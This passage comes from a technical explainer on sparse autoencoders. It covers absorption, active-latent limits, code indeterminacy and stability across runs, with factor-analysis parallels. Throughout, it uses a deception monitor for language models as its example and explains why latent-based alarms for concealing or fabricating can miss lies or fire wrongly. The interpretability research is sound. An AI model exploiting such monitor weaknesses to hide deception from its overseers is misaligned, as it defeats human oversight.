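Feature splitting, which gave Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary eleven latents for San Francisco, is related to absorption. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. They regard this as less harmful than absorption, because researchers can identify both latents and combine them. An absorbing latent is harder to find because its label doesn't include the absorbed feature.

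Dorrell derives both effects from the conditions for the lowest L1 loss. For a dictionary of two latents, take the tokens on which the first is inactive, and on each of them calculate

r = (z − m)/m

where z is the second latent's strength on that token and m is its average over all tokens. If θ is the angle between the two directions, −cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest values of r. For independent sparse features, r runs from −1 to a large positive number, so any angle is allowed. If fabricating never occurs without deception, z is zero whenever the deception latent is inactive. Then r is always −1 and cos θ must be 1, so the two latents would have to point in the same direction. This is why an optimal dictionary can't contain both a general latent and a narrower one that depends on it.

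Splitting and absorption both avoid this by making the latents mutually exclusive. In absorption, the general latent comes to represent "deception of some other kind". Wider dictionaries can also keep splitting latents. Whenever a token activates two latents with different directions, a single latent aligned with that token's activation vector could reconstruct it just as well with a smaller L1 penalty. With enough latents, an optimal dictionary can have one for every direction in which the data lie from a central point.

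Dorrell checked the condition on an autoencoder for GPT-2 small. None of the 14 million ordered pairs among about 3,700 latents violated it on the kind of web text used for training. Some pairs violated it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and these violations tended to be hierarchical. A dictionary that is nearly optimal for ordinary text may therefore be far from optimal for conversations in which a model deceives its user.

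The list of deception-related latents in Claude 3 Sonnet contained no single latent for deception as such. The model may have no general deception feature, or it may have one that the autoencoder did not capture in a single latent, because the autoencoder's training objective penalises a general latent that stays active alongside narrower ones.

### How many latents should be active

Researchers must also choose how many latents may be active, and many treat this as a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that the wrong number can change what the latents represent.

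A small example shows why. Suppose that a TopK autoencoder allows one active latent per token, while concealing and fabricating, again perpendicular with strength 1, occur together on a share q of tokens and singly on the rest. With the true directions, the squared error is 1 when both occur and 0 otherwise, so it averages q. If we tilt each direction towards the other by an angle θ, the average becomes

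(1 − q) sin²θ + q(1 − sin 2θ)

For a small tilt, the first term grows with the square of θ, while the second falls in proportion to θ. A small enough tilt therefore reduces the error if the features ever occur together. At q = 0.2, the best tilt is about 13 degrees, which cuts the error from 0.20 to 0.15.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved a general version of this, showing that when too few latents are active, the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error. In one experiment, they used five features, with two active on average, and started an autoencoder from the correct solution. Training moved it away from that solution when an average of 1.8 latents could be active instead of 2. One feature tended to occur with the other four, and the latents for those four each took on part of its direction. When the correlation was reversed, they took on a negative amount of that direction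 instead. Similarly, a latent for fabrication could contain some of the direction for dialogue and a negative amount of the direction for computer code.

They repeated the test with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With the limit set at 11 active latents, the autoencoder recovered every feature. With a limit of 18, it still learned many correct latents, but with a limit of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. At the limit of 5, the trained autoencoder's squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features, so a researcher choosing between them by reconstruction error would reject the correct dictionary. An autoencoder that started with too high a limit recovered when the limit was later lowered, but one that started with too low a limit didn't fully recover when it was raised.

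The right number of active latents for a language model is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for the setting at which the dictionary's columns overlap least, because mixing features makes them overlap more. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply below about 200 active latents, and performance on more than 100 labelled detection tasks also peaked near 200. Many published autoencoders allow fewer than 100. The evidence that such settings are too low is stronger than the evidence for exactly 200, since the overlap hardly changed over a wide range in one of the Gemma layers. There may also be no single right number, because with 750 active latents in another layer, some latents seemed to become less mixed while others became more mixed.

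Choosing the number of active latents resembles a psychologist's choice between varimax and quartimax, because a setting with no meaning of its own helps determine which factors appear. But varimax and quartimax solutions fit equally well, while changing the number of active latents also changes the fit. When that number is too low, the wrong directions fit better than the right ones.

### The geometry each design suits

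Designs also differ in the rule that makes a latent active. In the older ReLU design, a latent is active when a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries is above zero. The later JumpReLU design replaces zero with a learned threshold for each latent. In both designs, a flat boundary divides the vectors that activate a latent from those that don't. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, point out that such a latent can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates the concept from everything else. If a model represented the seriousness of a lie by how far the vector extends along one direction, a single ReLU latent could pick out the serious lies, but it couldn't pick out the mild ones without also including the serious ones.

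In a TopK autoencoder, whether a latent is active also depends on the other latents' scores. This allows more flexible boundaries, but every token gets the same number of active latents. Hindupur and colleagues argue that TopK suits concepts that differ in angle and occupy the same number of dimensions.

They tested these claims on artificial clusters of points, each representing a concept. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had F1 scores of 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but never exceeded 0.5 on one that a flat boundary couldn't. In another test, five clusters occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, while the other designs could use more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

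The team also built a design called SpaDE, which activates latents according to their distance from the activation vector. It scored 1 on both clusters in the first test, but they designed it for these difficulties and don't claim that it is best in general. Their tests used mutually exclusive concepts, whereas a sentence can be deceptive, polite and in French at once.

Deception may not be one-dimensional, as it would need to be for a single latent to represent it. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that refusal, hypothetical narrative and role-playing involve several directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) explains that a standard autoencoder captures a curved concept through a group of latents whose span contains it. Alternatively, landmark points along the curve can represent the concept. If the model's representation of deception were curved, a group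 of latents might be meaningful even though no single latent in it was.

The choice of design therefore determines which shapes the dictionary can describe, much as Thurstone's conditions allowed only factors that leave some tests unaffected. Researchers need evidence about the shape from a source other than the output of an autoencoder built with that design.

### What the best solution looks like

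Even when features are independent, the best autoencoder may recover them badly. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, derived a formula for an optimal solution in a simplified setting. The encoder and decoder share weights, there is no offset or L1 penalty, and overlapping features point in opposite directions or form regular polygons. In this solution, the latents point in exactly the right directions, but their activations can be wrong.

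One of their examples has three features 120 degrees apart in a plane, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Each latent's entry in the code is its feature's strength minus half the sum of the other two, with negative results set to zero. This gives a code of 0.3, 0 and 0, which omits two of the three active features.

Part of this loss is unavoidable because equal amounts of the three directions cancel. Strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 therefore give the same activation vector, and no method could distinguish the two cases using that vector alone. But a better encoder could at least find 0.4, 0.2 and 0, strengths that reconstruct the vector exactly. The simple encoder misses the second feature because it calculates each entry separately, without first determining which other features are present.

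Cui and colleagues prove that the optimal solution is unique and fully recovers the features when there are as many latents as features, no two feature directions form an acute angle, and each feature's probability of being active approaches zero. In that limit, almost every input with an active feature has only one, so no other feature interferes with it. Language models are far from this limit if the roughly 200 active latents suggested for Gemma and Llama are even approximately right.

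Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that an autoencoder can fail to recover the true features even when they are extremely sparse. In that limit, the reconstruction error is approximately a sum of separate errors, one for each feature, and that sum is zero whenever the autoencoder reconstructs every feature's direction. This doesn't require one latent per feature. For example, an autoencoder with four ReLU latents, two pointing in opposite directions along each of two perpendicular axes, can reconstruct every vector in the plane of those axes exactly, whichever way the axes are turned. Tang and colleagues trained autoencoders that reached almost zero error even though none of the learned directions matched a true feature.

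Training can also stop before it reaches the best solution. In another of their examples, two perpendicular features never occur together, and the autoencoder has two latents. One latent responds equally to both features and points halfway between them, while the other is never active. The error is well above zero, but slightly changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't reduce it. If the features were concealing and fabricating, an automatic labeller would probably call the active latent "deception", even though the two never occur together in the data. Restarting inactive latents can help training escape such solutions, and it lowered the final error in an autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B.

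Tang and colleagues compared autoencoder designs on artificial data with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, where each feature was active about 1% of the time. TopK recovered 85% of the features, while ReLU and JumpReLU recovered none. The sparsity settings differed greatly, however, so this doesn't show that TopK is the better design. Each input had about 10 active features on average, but the ReLU autoencoder used nearly 2,800 latents per input, compared with 54 for TopK.

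They also fixed some latents near known feature directions, which raised TopK's recovery to 88%. As in confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher supplies part of the answer in advance. Fixing a latent to a direction derived from labelled examples of deception would make the dictionary more determinate, but it wouldn't show that the labelled direction was the model's own.

### An algorithm with a recovery guarantee

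Despite these failures, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, developed a training algorithm that recovers the true features for a specified kind of data. It adjusts each latent's offset during training to control how often the latent is active. In the 2026 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues report that a latent reliably learns a single feature when it is active about as often as that feature occurs. This fits the finding that the wrong overall number of active latents produces mixtures, and it suggests that rare and common features need different settings.

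The proof covers a simplified version of the algorithm, with fixed offsets, random feature directions and latents that learn independently. A more practical version divides the latents into groups with different target frequencies. Chen and colleagues applied it to language models with up to 2 billion parameters and report better results than standard methods. Those results are empirical, because the proof applies only to data that follow their model of the data.

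In that model, each activation vector is a sum of features with non-negative strengths, and the following conditions hold:

- No vector contains more than a small, fixed number of features.
- Each feature has a substantial average strength when it is present.
- The features' directions are nearly perpendicular.
- Among the vectors that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature is far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.

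Any other dictionary that meets these conditions and explains the same data must have nearly the same directions, except that it may split a feature into several parts. Chen and colleagues tested the last condition with 256 features, where 1/√n is about 6%. Their algorithm's recovery rate fell sharply as co-occurrence approached that level.

The limit becomes stricter as the number of features grows, from 1% with 10,000 features to 0.1% with a million. It also excludes common features, even independent ones. If a feature for dialogue is active on 5% of tokens regardless of what else is present, it accompanies every other feature 5% of the time, which is enough to break the condition in a language model with 10,000 features. If a feature for fabricating is never active without a general deception feature, the deception feature accompanies it 100% of the time, which breaks the condition for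 any number of features.

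## If the directions are fixed, are the activations fixed too?

Even if the psychologist has chosen a rotation and knows the loadings exactly, that doesn't determine how strongly each person tends to conceal or to fabricate. The factor scores measure these tendencies, and they have a separate indeterminacy that remains after the rotation is fixed. In a sparse autoencoder, the equivalent of the factor scores is the code. A deception monitor depends on the code because it raises an alarm when a latent becomes active.

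### More unknowns than equations

For one person with p measures, the model x = Λf + ε gives p equations. The unknowns are the person's m factor scores and p remainders, so there are m more unknowns than equations. With four measures and two factors, that is four equations in six unknowns. Testing another person adds four equations and six unknowns. A fifth measure adds one equation per person but also one unknown, its remainder, so each person is still two equations short. This shortfall remains even when we know the correlations for the whole population, so it is not a sampling problem, as Steiger (1994) stresses in *Factor Analysis in the 1980’s and the 1990’s*.

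The best the psychologist can do is to estimate each score by regression, using the weighted sum of the measures that correlates most highly with the factor. Call this estimate f̂ and its correlation with the factor ρ. The model requires each factor to have variance 1, but the variance of f̂ is only ρ², the share of the factor's variance that the measures can predict. To get scores that satisfy the model, the psychologist has to add something that the measures can't supply:

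f′ = f̂ + √(1 − ρ²) s

Here s can be any variable with mean 0 and variance 1 that is uncorrelated with the measures, such as suitably scaled dice rolls. With several factors, the added parts must also have the right correlations with one another. The remainders become x − Λf′, so Λf′ and the remainders still add up exactly to the measures x. The new scores and remainders meet every assumption about variances and correlations.

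### Guttman's bound

In 1955, the psychometrician Louis Guttman worked out how far apart two valid sets of scores can be. The most different set comes from reversing the sign of s:

f″ = f̂ − √(1 − ρ²) s

Both sets have variance 1. They share f̂, which contributes ρ² to their covariance, and the parts with opposite signs contribute −(1 − ρ²). Their correlation is therefore

ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1

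If ρ² is 0.9, two valid sets of scores can have a correlation as low as 0.8. At that correlation, if the scores are normally distributed, only about 56% of the people in the top tenth on one set would be in the top tenth on the other.

If ρ² is 0.5, the two sets can be completely uncorrelated, even though the estimate's correlation with the factor is 0.71, which most psychologists would call strong. Someone with an estimated score of 0.5 and an s of 1.5 would score 1.56 on one set and −0.56 on the other. Peeters pictures the valid scores as arrows on a cone around the estimate. With ρ² at 0.5, each arrow is 45 degrees from the estimate, so arrows on opposite sides of the cone are at right angles. When ρ² is lower, the two sets can be negatively correlated, so that people who score high on one tend to score low on the other.

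The table applies the bound to the four measures of deceptive behaviour.

| Factor | ρ² | Lowest correlation between valid scores |
|---|---|---|
| Concealing or fabricating, uncorrelated | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| General deception, alongside a contrast | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Contrast between concealing and fabricating | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| General tendency behind correlated concealing and fabricating | 0.55 | 0.10 |

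In the last row, two psychologists could agree on the data, the model and every loading, yet have almost unrelated scores for "general deception". More measures of concealing and fabricating would help only up to a point. Even if we knew everyone's exact scores on both narrower factors, ρ² for the general tendency would be 0.64, and two valid sets of scores could correlate as low as 0.28. To do better, the psychologists would have to measure other kinds of deception. Peeters expects high indeterminacy in higher-order factors generally, because each is inferred from only a few lower-order factors.

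### Is this more than ordinary uncertainty?

Edwin Wilson raised the problem in 1928, in a review of Spearman's book *The Abilities of Man*. He pointed out that more than one set of scores could serve as g. This was awkward for Spearman, who had presented g as something each person has a definite amount of. In the 1930s, H. T. H. Piaggio separated g into a part the tests determine and a part they don't, and showed that the second part vanishes as the number of tests goes to infinity.

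In the 1970s Peter Schönemann revived the argument, which Steiger, in *Factor Indeterminacy in the 1930’s and the 1970’s*, calls the same issue researchers had discussed four decades earlier. In 1976 Schönemann and Steiger described an alternative in which scores must be weighted sums of the measures. These scores, called components, contain nothing arbitrary, but the remainders can no longer all be uncorrelated, so components don't fully explain why the measures correlate.

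David Bartholomew replied in the 1980s that score indeterminacy was ordinary uncertainty, and that critics had confused an unknown value with an ill-defined one. In his view, a person's score is a random quantity that we haven't observed. Given the person's results on the measures, it has a probability distribution centred on f̂ with variance 1 − ρ², and the psychologist should report that spread.

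Michael Maraun rejected this answer in 1996. Bartholomew's distribution describes uncertainty about a single true factor, but the model doesn't single one out. Any variable that satisfies the model's equations is a common factor, and infinitely many variables do. Maraun thought the idea of one true factor came from outside the model.

Some defenders of the factor model have tried to single out one set of factor scores by treating the measures as a sample from an unlimited domain of similar measures, which would determine the scores completely. Steiger calls this circular, because nobody has defined such a domain without already assuming the factor. If a new measure fails to fit, a researcher can always say it came from the wrong domain.

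Peeters agrees with Bartholomew that researchers should report the uncertainty, but denies that this solves the problem. The most probable scores have too little variance and correlate with their remainders, so they don't satisfy the factor model.

This dispute depends on whether anything besides the equations makes one set of scores correct. If the tendency to conceal had a known basis in the brain, Bartholomew's account would be natural, since there would be a fact to be uncertain about. A psychologist with only the correlations is in the position Maraun describes. Researchers have better prospects with a language model, because they can examine and alter its computations. If a later layer used a particular quantity as the amount of concealing, that quantity would be the true score, but a dictionary doesn't show whether any layer does this.

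### What more measures can do

Although each new measure brings its own unknown remainder, many measures together still help, because uncorrelated remainders tend to cancel in an average. For a single factor with the same loading λ on all p measures,

ρ² = pλ² / (1 + (p − 1)λ²)

If the factor explains half the variance of each measure, ρ² is 0.5 with one measure, 0.8 with four, 0.9 with nine and 0.99 with 99. If it explains only 1%, ρ² reaches 0.5 with 99 measures and 0.9 with 891.

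Peeters proves a general version of this. Score indeterminacy vanishes as p goes to infinity, provided that

- the loadings are already settled, and no factor's loadings are a combination of the others'
- the number of factors stays finite and below half the number of measures
- the number of measures that depend on each factor grows in proportion to p
- the non-zero loadings don't shrink towards zero relative to the noise.

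Some indeterminacy remains at any finite p. Peeters concludes that the factor model may be unsuitable for traditional behavioural surveys but works well for data with thousands of variables. The theorem also implies that forcing loadings to zero to get simple structure makes the scores less determinate, because it leaves fewer measures for each factor. Peeters therefore prefers to fit the model without a sparsity penalty and rotate towards simple structure afterwards.

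An activation vector can have thousands of entries, but this result requires more measures than factors, and a sparse autoencoder usually has more latents than the vector has entries. For example, Nelson and colleagues trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M, a small language model whose activation vectors have 768 entries. Even if the reconstruction were perfect, each vector would give 768 equations in 4,096 unknowns. If we assumed only that the latents were uncorrelated, their average ρ² could be at most 768/4,096, or about 0.19. For a latent with that value, two valid sets of activations could correlate at about −0.6.

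A wider language model wouldn't necessarily help, because it might also represent more features. We have to rely on sparsity to make up for having fewer equations than unknowns. If we know which 40 latents are active, we have 768 equations in 40 unknowns, and we can normally solve for their strengths. Finding out which 40 are active is harder, and a deception monitor depends on that information.

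### One dictionary, several codes

A trained autoencoder always gives the same code for the same activation vector, because its encoder is a fixed function. The psychologist's regression formula likewise gives one estimate per person. The code is still indeterminate if another encoder, equally accurate and equally sparse, would give a different one for the same vector.

Nelson and colleagues prove that the activations can differ even when the dictionary is fixed. They construct a dictionary and consider continuous encoders that activate at most k latents and keep the reconstruction error below some level. For any such encoder that uses certain columns of the dictionary at all, there is another continuous encoder within the same limits that activates different latents on some inputs.

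The construction puts four dictionary columns in one plane. For example, the concealing direction could be (1, 0), the fabricating direction (0, 1), and the other two columns (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). Either pair can reconstruct any vector in the plane. The vector (2, 2) can be coded as the concealing and fabricating latents with strength 2 each, or as the other two latents with strength 1.49 each. Both codes use two active latents, so limiting that number doesn't determine which code an encoder produces. A monitor on the concealing latent would read 2 if the encoder produced the first code and 0 if it produced the second, even if every training run found these same four columns.

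The proof uses an unusual dictionary whose columns all lie in a space of only k dimensions. The columns of trained dictionaries span many more dimensions. The theorem therefore shows that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes, but not how unstable the codes of trained autoencoders are.

### A condition that researchers can measure

A restricted isometry condition, like the one in Peng and colleagues' theorem, rules out such dictionaries. Nelson and colleagues start from a version with an upper limit as well as a lower one:

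(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sparse z. A small δ means that any few columns are nearly perpendicular to one another. To compare two codes with 40 active latents each, we would have to check sets of up to 80 latents. A dictionary of 4,096 latents has about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of that size.

Nelson and colleagues relax the condition to cover only combinations of latents that arise from the data. For every pair of inputs, they take the latents active on either input and require the inequality to hold for every code that uses only those latents. This approximate restricted isometry condition still covers two latents that are never active on the same input, because each can be active on a different input in the pair. It leaves out a set of latents only if no two inputs between them activate the whole set.

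To estimate how well a dictionary meets this condition, they take the 80 latents with the largest scores on an input, add up each latent's squared cosines with the other 79, and average the totals. The average is 0 if the latents' directions are all perpendicular and about 0.10 if they are random directions in 768 dimensions. It was 0.183 for an ordinary TopK autoencoder on Pythia-160M.

This average can hide a pair of latents that the encoder can easily confuse. If two of the 80 latents have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, they add only 0.02 to the average, but they raise δ to at least 0.9.

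Nelson and colleagues then prove that, under three further assumptions, two autoencoders that meet the condition must have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, apart from order and sign. Every latent must appear in two sets of active latents that have no other latent in common, no two latents may always occur together, and the strengths within each set must vary enough. The difference between the two autoencoders shrinks to zero as their reconstruction error does. When the researchers checked the proof in Lean with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, they found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak. The theorem still holds under the stronger assumption they replaced it with.

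The theorem requires far more accuracy than current autoencoders achieve. With 40 active latents, the proof allows a reconstruction error of at most about 1% of the activation vector's length on every input. The autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M typically had an error of about 40%. The theorem therefore suggests what to improve, but it can't be used to show that those autoencoders' codes are stable.

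### Measured gains in stability

Nelson and colleagues changed three parts of the TopK design:

1. The code may contain negative entries. A standard autoencoder needs separate latents for a direction and its opposite, which uses up latents and makes some columns as similar as possible apart from sign. The modified rule, AbsTopK, which other researchers had proposed, keeps the k entries that are largest in absolute value.
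2. A penalty during training pushes latents that score highly on the same input towards being perpendicular.
3. The encoder works in five steps instead of one. At each step, it uses the current code to correct its choice of latents, so it can take account of which other features are present. A one-step encoder calculates each score separately, which is the weakness that Cui and colleagues analysed.

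The version with the first two changes is called iSAE, for identifiable sparse autoencoder, and the version with all three is iSAE-ME. To test them, the researchers trained each design several times from different random starting points and matched the latents of each pair of runs by direction. They then divided the number of latents active in both runs by the number active in at least one. The table gives this overlap for artificial data with 4,096 random directions, for Pythia-160M, and for DINOv2, an image model.

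| Design | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.519 |
| AbsTopK | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.524 |
| iSAE | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.585 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.356 |

On the artificial data, the full design is almost perfectly stable. The comparison somewhat favours the new designs, because the data contained negative strengths, which TopK can't represent with a single latent. AbsTopK's dictionaries were very similar across runs, with an average cosine of 0.935 between matched latents, but its codes overlapped by only 0.487. Replacing the encoder with a slower standard algorithm that searches for a sparse code step by step raised the overlap to 0.914. So the dictionary nearly determined the codes, but the one-step encoder failed to find them.

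The results on real activations are less consistent. On Pythia-160M, allowing negative entries gave the largest gain. Adding the penalty brought the columns closer to perpendicular but reduced the overlap from 0.631 to 0.526. The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but was less stable than plain TopK. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. On DINOv2, iSAE was the most stable. The more stable designs were no better at detecting labelled concepts in Pythia-160M, where all four had accuracies between 0.906 and 0.909.

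The slower algorithm was also less consistent than the trained encoders on real activations. With the AbsTopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M, its overlap was 0.398, compared with 0.631 for the encoders. If the activation vector and dictionary fully determined the code, a good search should be at least as consistent as the encoders. Some of the encoders' consistency may therefore come from similar training rather than from the data allowing only one code.

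### Consequences for a monitor

Two TopK runs on Pythia-160M had an overlap of 0.398, which means they shared about 23 of the 40 latents active on each token. If a latent was active in one run, its counterpart in the other was active on the same token only about 57% of the time. With AbsTopK, this rose to about 77%. These are averages over all latents, so a particular deception latent could be much more or less stable. Some of the disagreement also comes from differences between the dictionaries rather than from the encoders.

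The overlap counts a barely active latent as much as a strongly active one, so a monitor that reacts only to strong activations might do better. But strong activations differed too. The distance between matched codes was about half the average length of a code for TopK and about a fifth for AbsTopK.

If a company finds a latent whose direction closely matches a deception latent from an earlier run, it can't assume that the old alarm threshold still works or that the new latent will activate on the same lies. It has to test the activations on examples where it knows whether the model was deceiving someone. The same applies if it keeps the dictionary and replaces only the encoder.

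A monitor could instead ignore the encoder and measure the activation vector's projection onto the latent's direction. Like Schönemann and Steiger's components, the projection is uniquely determined once the direction is fixed, but it doesn't separate overlapping features. If the concealing and fabricating directions are less than 90 degrees apart, fabricating alone produces a positive projection onto the concealing direction and could set off an alarm meant for concealing.

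## Do dictionaries trained separately find the same features?

The uniqueness theorems describe what perfect training on unlimited data would find. Researchers test ordinary training by training several autoencoders on the same language model, changing only the random starting weights, and counting how many latents reappear. The share that reappears ranges from 30% to over 90% across studies. Differences in dictionary size and in what counts as a match explain much of this range, and rare latents are the least likely to reappear.

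### Counting shared latents

Two runs can learn the same latents in a different order, so researchers first have to match the latents across runs. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They applied it once to the dictionary columns and once to the encoder weights, which determine when each latent activates. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings matched it to the same latent, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

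Their main test used TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents, trained on the output of one layer's MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) in Pythia-160M. Every run used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, but two runs shared only 42% of their latents. Two dictionaries of 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, shared 30%.

Adding more runs only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The best-fitting curve for this decline levelled off above zero, so some latents might never reappear, however many runs the researchers added.

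Latents that appeared in many runs tended to have more accurate labels, but some that appeared in only one run also had very accurate labels. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given only its label could tell with 87% accuracy which passages activated it, yet the latent matched to it in the other run was almost unrelated. A clear label such as "deception" therefore doesn't show that another run would find the same latent. Failing to find a deception latent in one run also doesn't show that the model has no such feature, because each run misses some interpretable latents.

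Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap fell when they added latents or allowed more of them to be active, and rose with longer training. In GPT-2, overlap was higher for ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty than for TopK ones. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but that researchers shouldn't treat it as a complete list of the features a model uses.

### Scoring the average similarity

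Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should report consistency between runs as a standard measure of quality, and they propose a score for it:

S = (|cos θ₁| + |cos θ₂| + … + |cos θₘ|)/m

Here θᵢ is the angle between latent i's column and its partner's column in the other run, under the best one-to-one pairing. The score is an average similarity, so a score of 0.80 doesn't mean 80% of the latents are the same.

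The first test used artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. TopK dictionaries with the right size and number of active latents scored 0.97 against the true features, and pairs of runs agreed about as well with each other. A ReLU design with an L1 penalty scored 0.63 against the true features, barely above the score of about 0.6 that random directions would get in so few dimensions.

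Giving the autoencoder too many latents lowered the agreement between runs without much reducing how well it recovered the true features. With 80 features and 160 latents, the best-matching latents scored 0.95 against the true features, but two runs scored only 0.77 against each other. Each run had found nearly all the features and filled its spare latents differently. Runs can therefore disagree even when true features exist. With 800 features and only 80 latents, both scores were low, at 0.74 and 0.62.

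On Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents, TopK scored 0.82 and the L1 design 0.47. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents, TopK scored 0.79. Two random dictionaries of the size used for Pythia would score about 0.14, so these results are far above chance. Paired latents with higher cosines also had more similar labels. When a language model rated the similarity of the labels from 1 to 10, pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while the pairs with the lowest cosines averaged 1.7.

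But these are best-case scores, because Song and colleagues tried several settings for each design and reported the one with the highest agreement. For TopK on Pythia-160M, agreement was highest with 20 active latents, the lowest number they tried. On Gemma-2-2B it was highest with 80, well below the roughly 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests suggested for that model. If too low a limit on active latents forces them to mix features, the setting with the highest agreement could be one where separately trained dictionaries learn the same mixtures.

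### Latents that combine simpler ones

Dictionaries of different sizes can also learn different features because the larger one combines features that the smaller one keeps separate. Suppose a model has three features for kinds of deception (concealing, fabricating and bluffing) and three for settings (business, politics and romance). A dictionary with six latents can have one for each feature and use two for each deceptive passage. A dictionary with nine can have one for each combination, such as fabricating in business, and use only one per passage. The sparsity rule favours the larger dictionary, although it has no latent for fabricating in general.

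*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* reports two experiments. The first, called stitching, used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. The researchers inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. The error fell if the new latent added information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and rose if the smaller dictionary already contained that information, which was now counted twice.

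Both cases were common. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary reconstructed passages with that phrase particularly badly. Smaller dictionaries are therefore incomplete. Other latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations.

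To test this, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the columns of a dictionary with 49,152 latents, in place of activation vectors. This meta-dictionary had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each column. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. Given the labels of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Many of the parts also closely resembled latents in a dictionary with 3,072 latents trained directly on GPT-2.

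The large dictionary's latents are therefore often not atomic, meaning that simpler parts can describe them. But those parts may not be the model's own features, because the meta-dictionary explained only 55% of the variance in the columns and came from the same kind of sparse training whose results are in question.

### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues offer the strongest case that separate dictionaries do find the same features. Their uniqueness theorem required exact reconstruction, but a second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small to include every feature. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and rank the features from most to least common. If a dictionary has m latents, let T(m) be the sum of the frequencies of all features ranked below m. The theorem guarantees that the dictionary includes a good approximation of feature i if

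pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. The guarantee applies to any dictionary whose error is within a fixed factor of the lowest possible. It assumes that every input has the same number of active features, that the autoencoder allows that number, that any two features sometimes occur apart, and that their strengths vary enough.

A dictionary could contain just the m most common features, so the lowest possible error is at most proportional to T(m). Misrepresenting a feature adds error on many of the inputs where it is active. If the feature is much more common than T(m), a dictionary must represent it properly to get close to the lowest possible error.

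How much this guarantees depends on how quickly the frequencies fall. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m. With 10,000 latents and C = 1, the theorem covers the 100 most common features, and covering 200 would take 40,000 latents. If frequencies fall only as 1/i, as word frequencies roughly do, and there are ten times as many features as latents, T(m) is larger than the frequency of even the most common feature, so the theorem guarantees nothing. In simulations, though, autoencoders recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

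The theorem predicts that common features will persist as dictionaries grow, and that dictionaries trained on different data will share the features that are common in both datasets. Peng and colleagues tested this on two text-embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole passage into a single vector for uses such as search. They embedded about 90 million texts and trained TopK dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents.

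In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% of the latents for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries. Comparing the latents' activations on the same texts, instead of their directions, gave figures of 60% and 66%. Larger dictionaries therefore learn many of the same latents as smaller ones.

They also trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on different collections of text, such as one with Wikipedia material and one without. Pairs of these dictionaries shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal components fitted to the same collections overlapped by at most 15%, and usually by close to zero. They are a fairly weak baseline, because components that explain similar amounts of variance can rotate among themselves after a small change in the data. But an overlap of up to 59% across different texts is still good evidence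 that sparse training finds something that comes from the models themselves.

A version of the theorem for nested features predicts that a general latent lost to absorption will return once the dictionary is large enough. In the Gemini dictionaries, the latent for words starting with A was active on 96% of the words starting with "ab" at a dictionary size of 512 latents, 24% at 2,048 and 95% at 131,072. But the larger dictionaries also allowed more latents to be active at once, and the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed 128 at every size. The limit on active latents was therefore probably the main cause of the dip.

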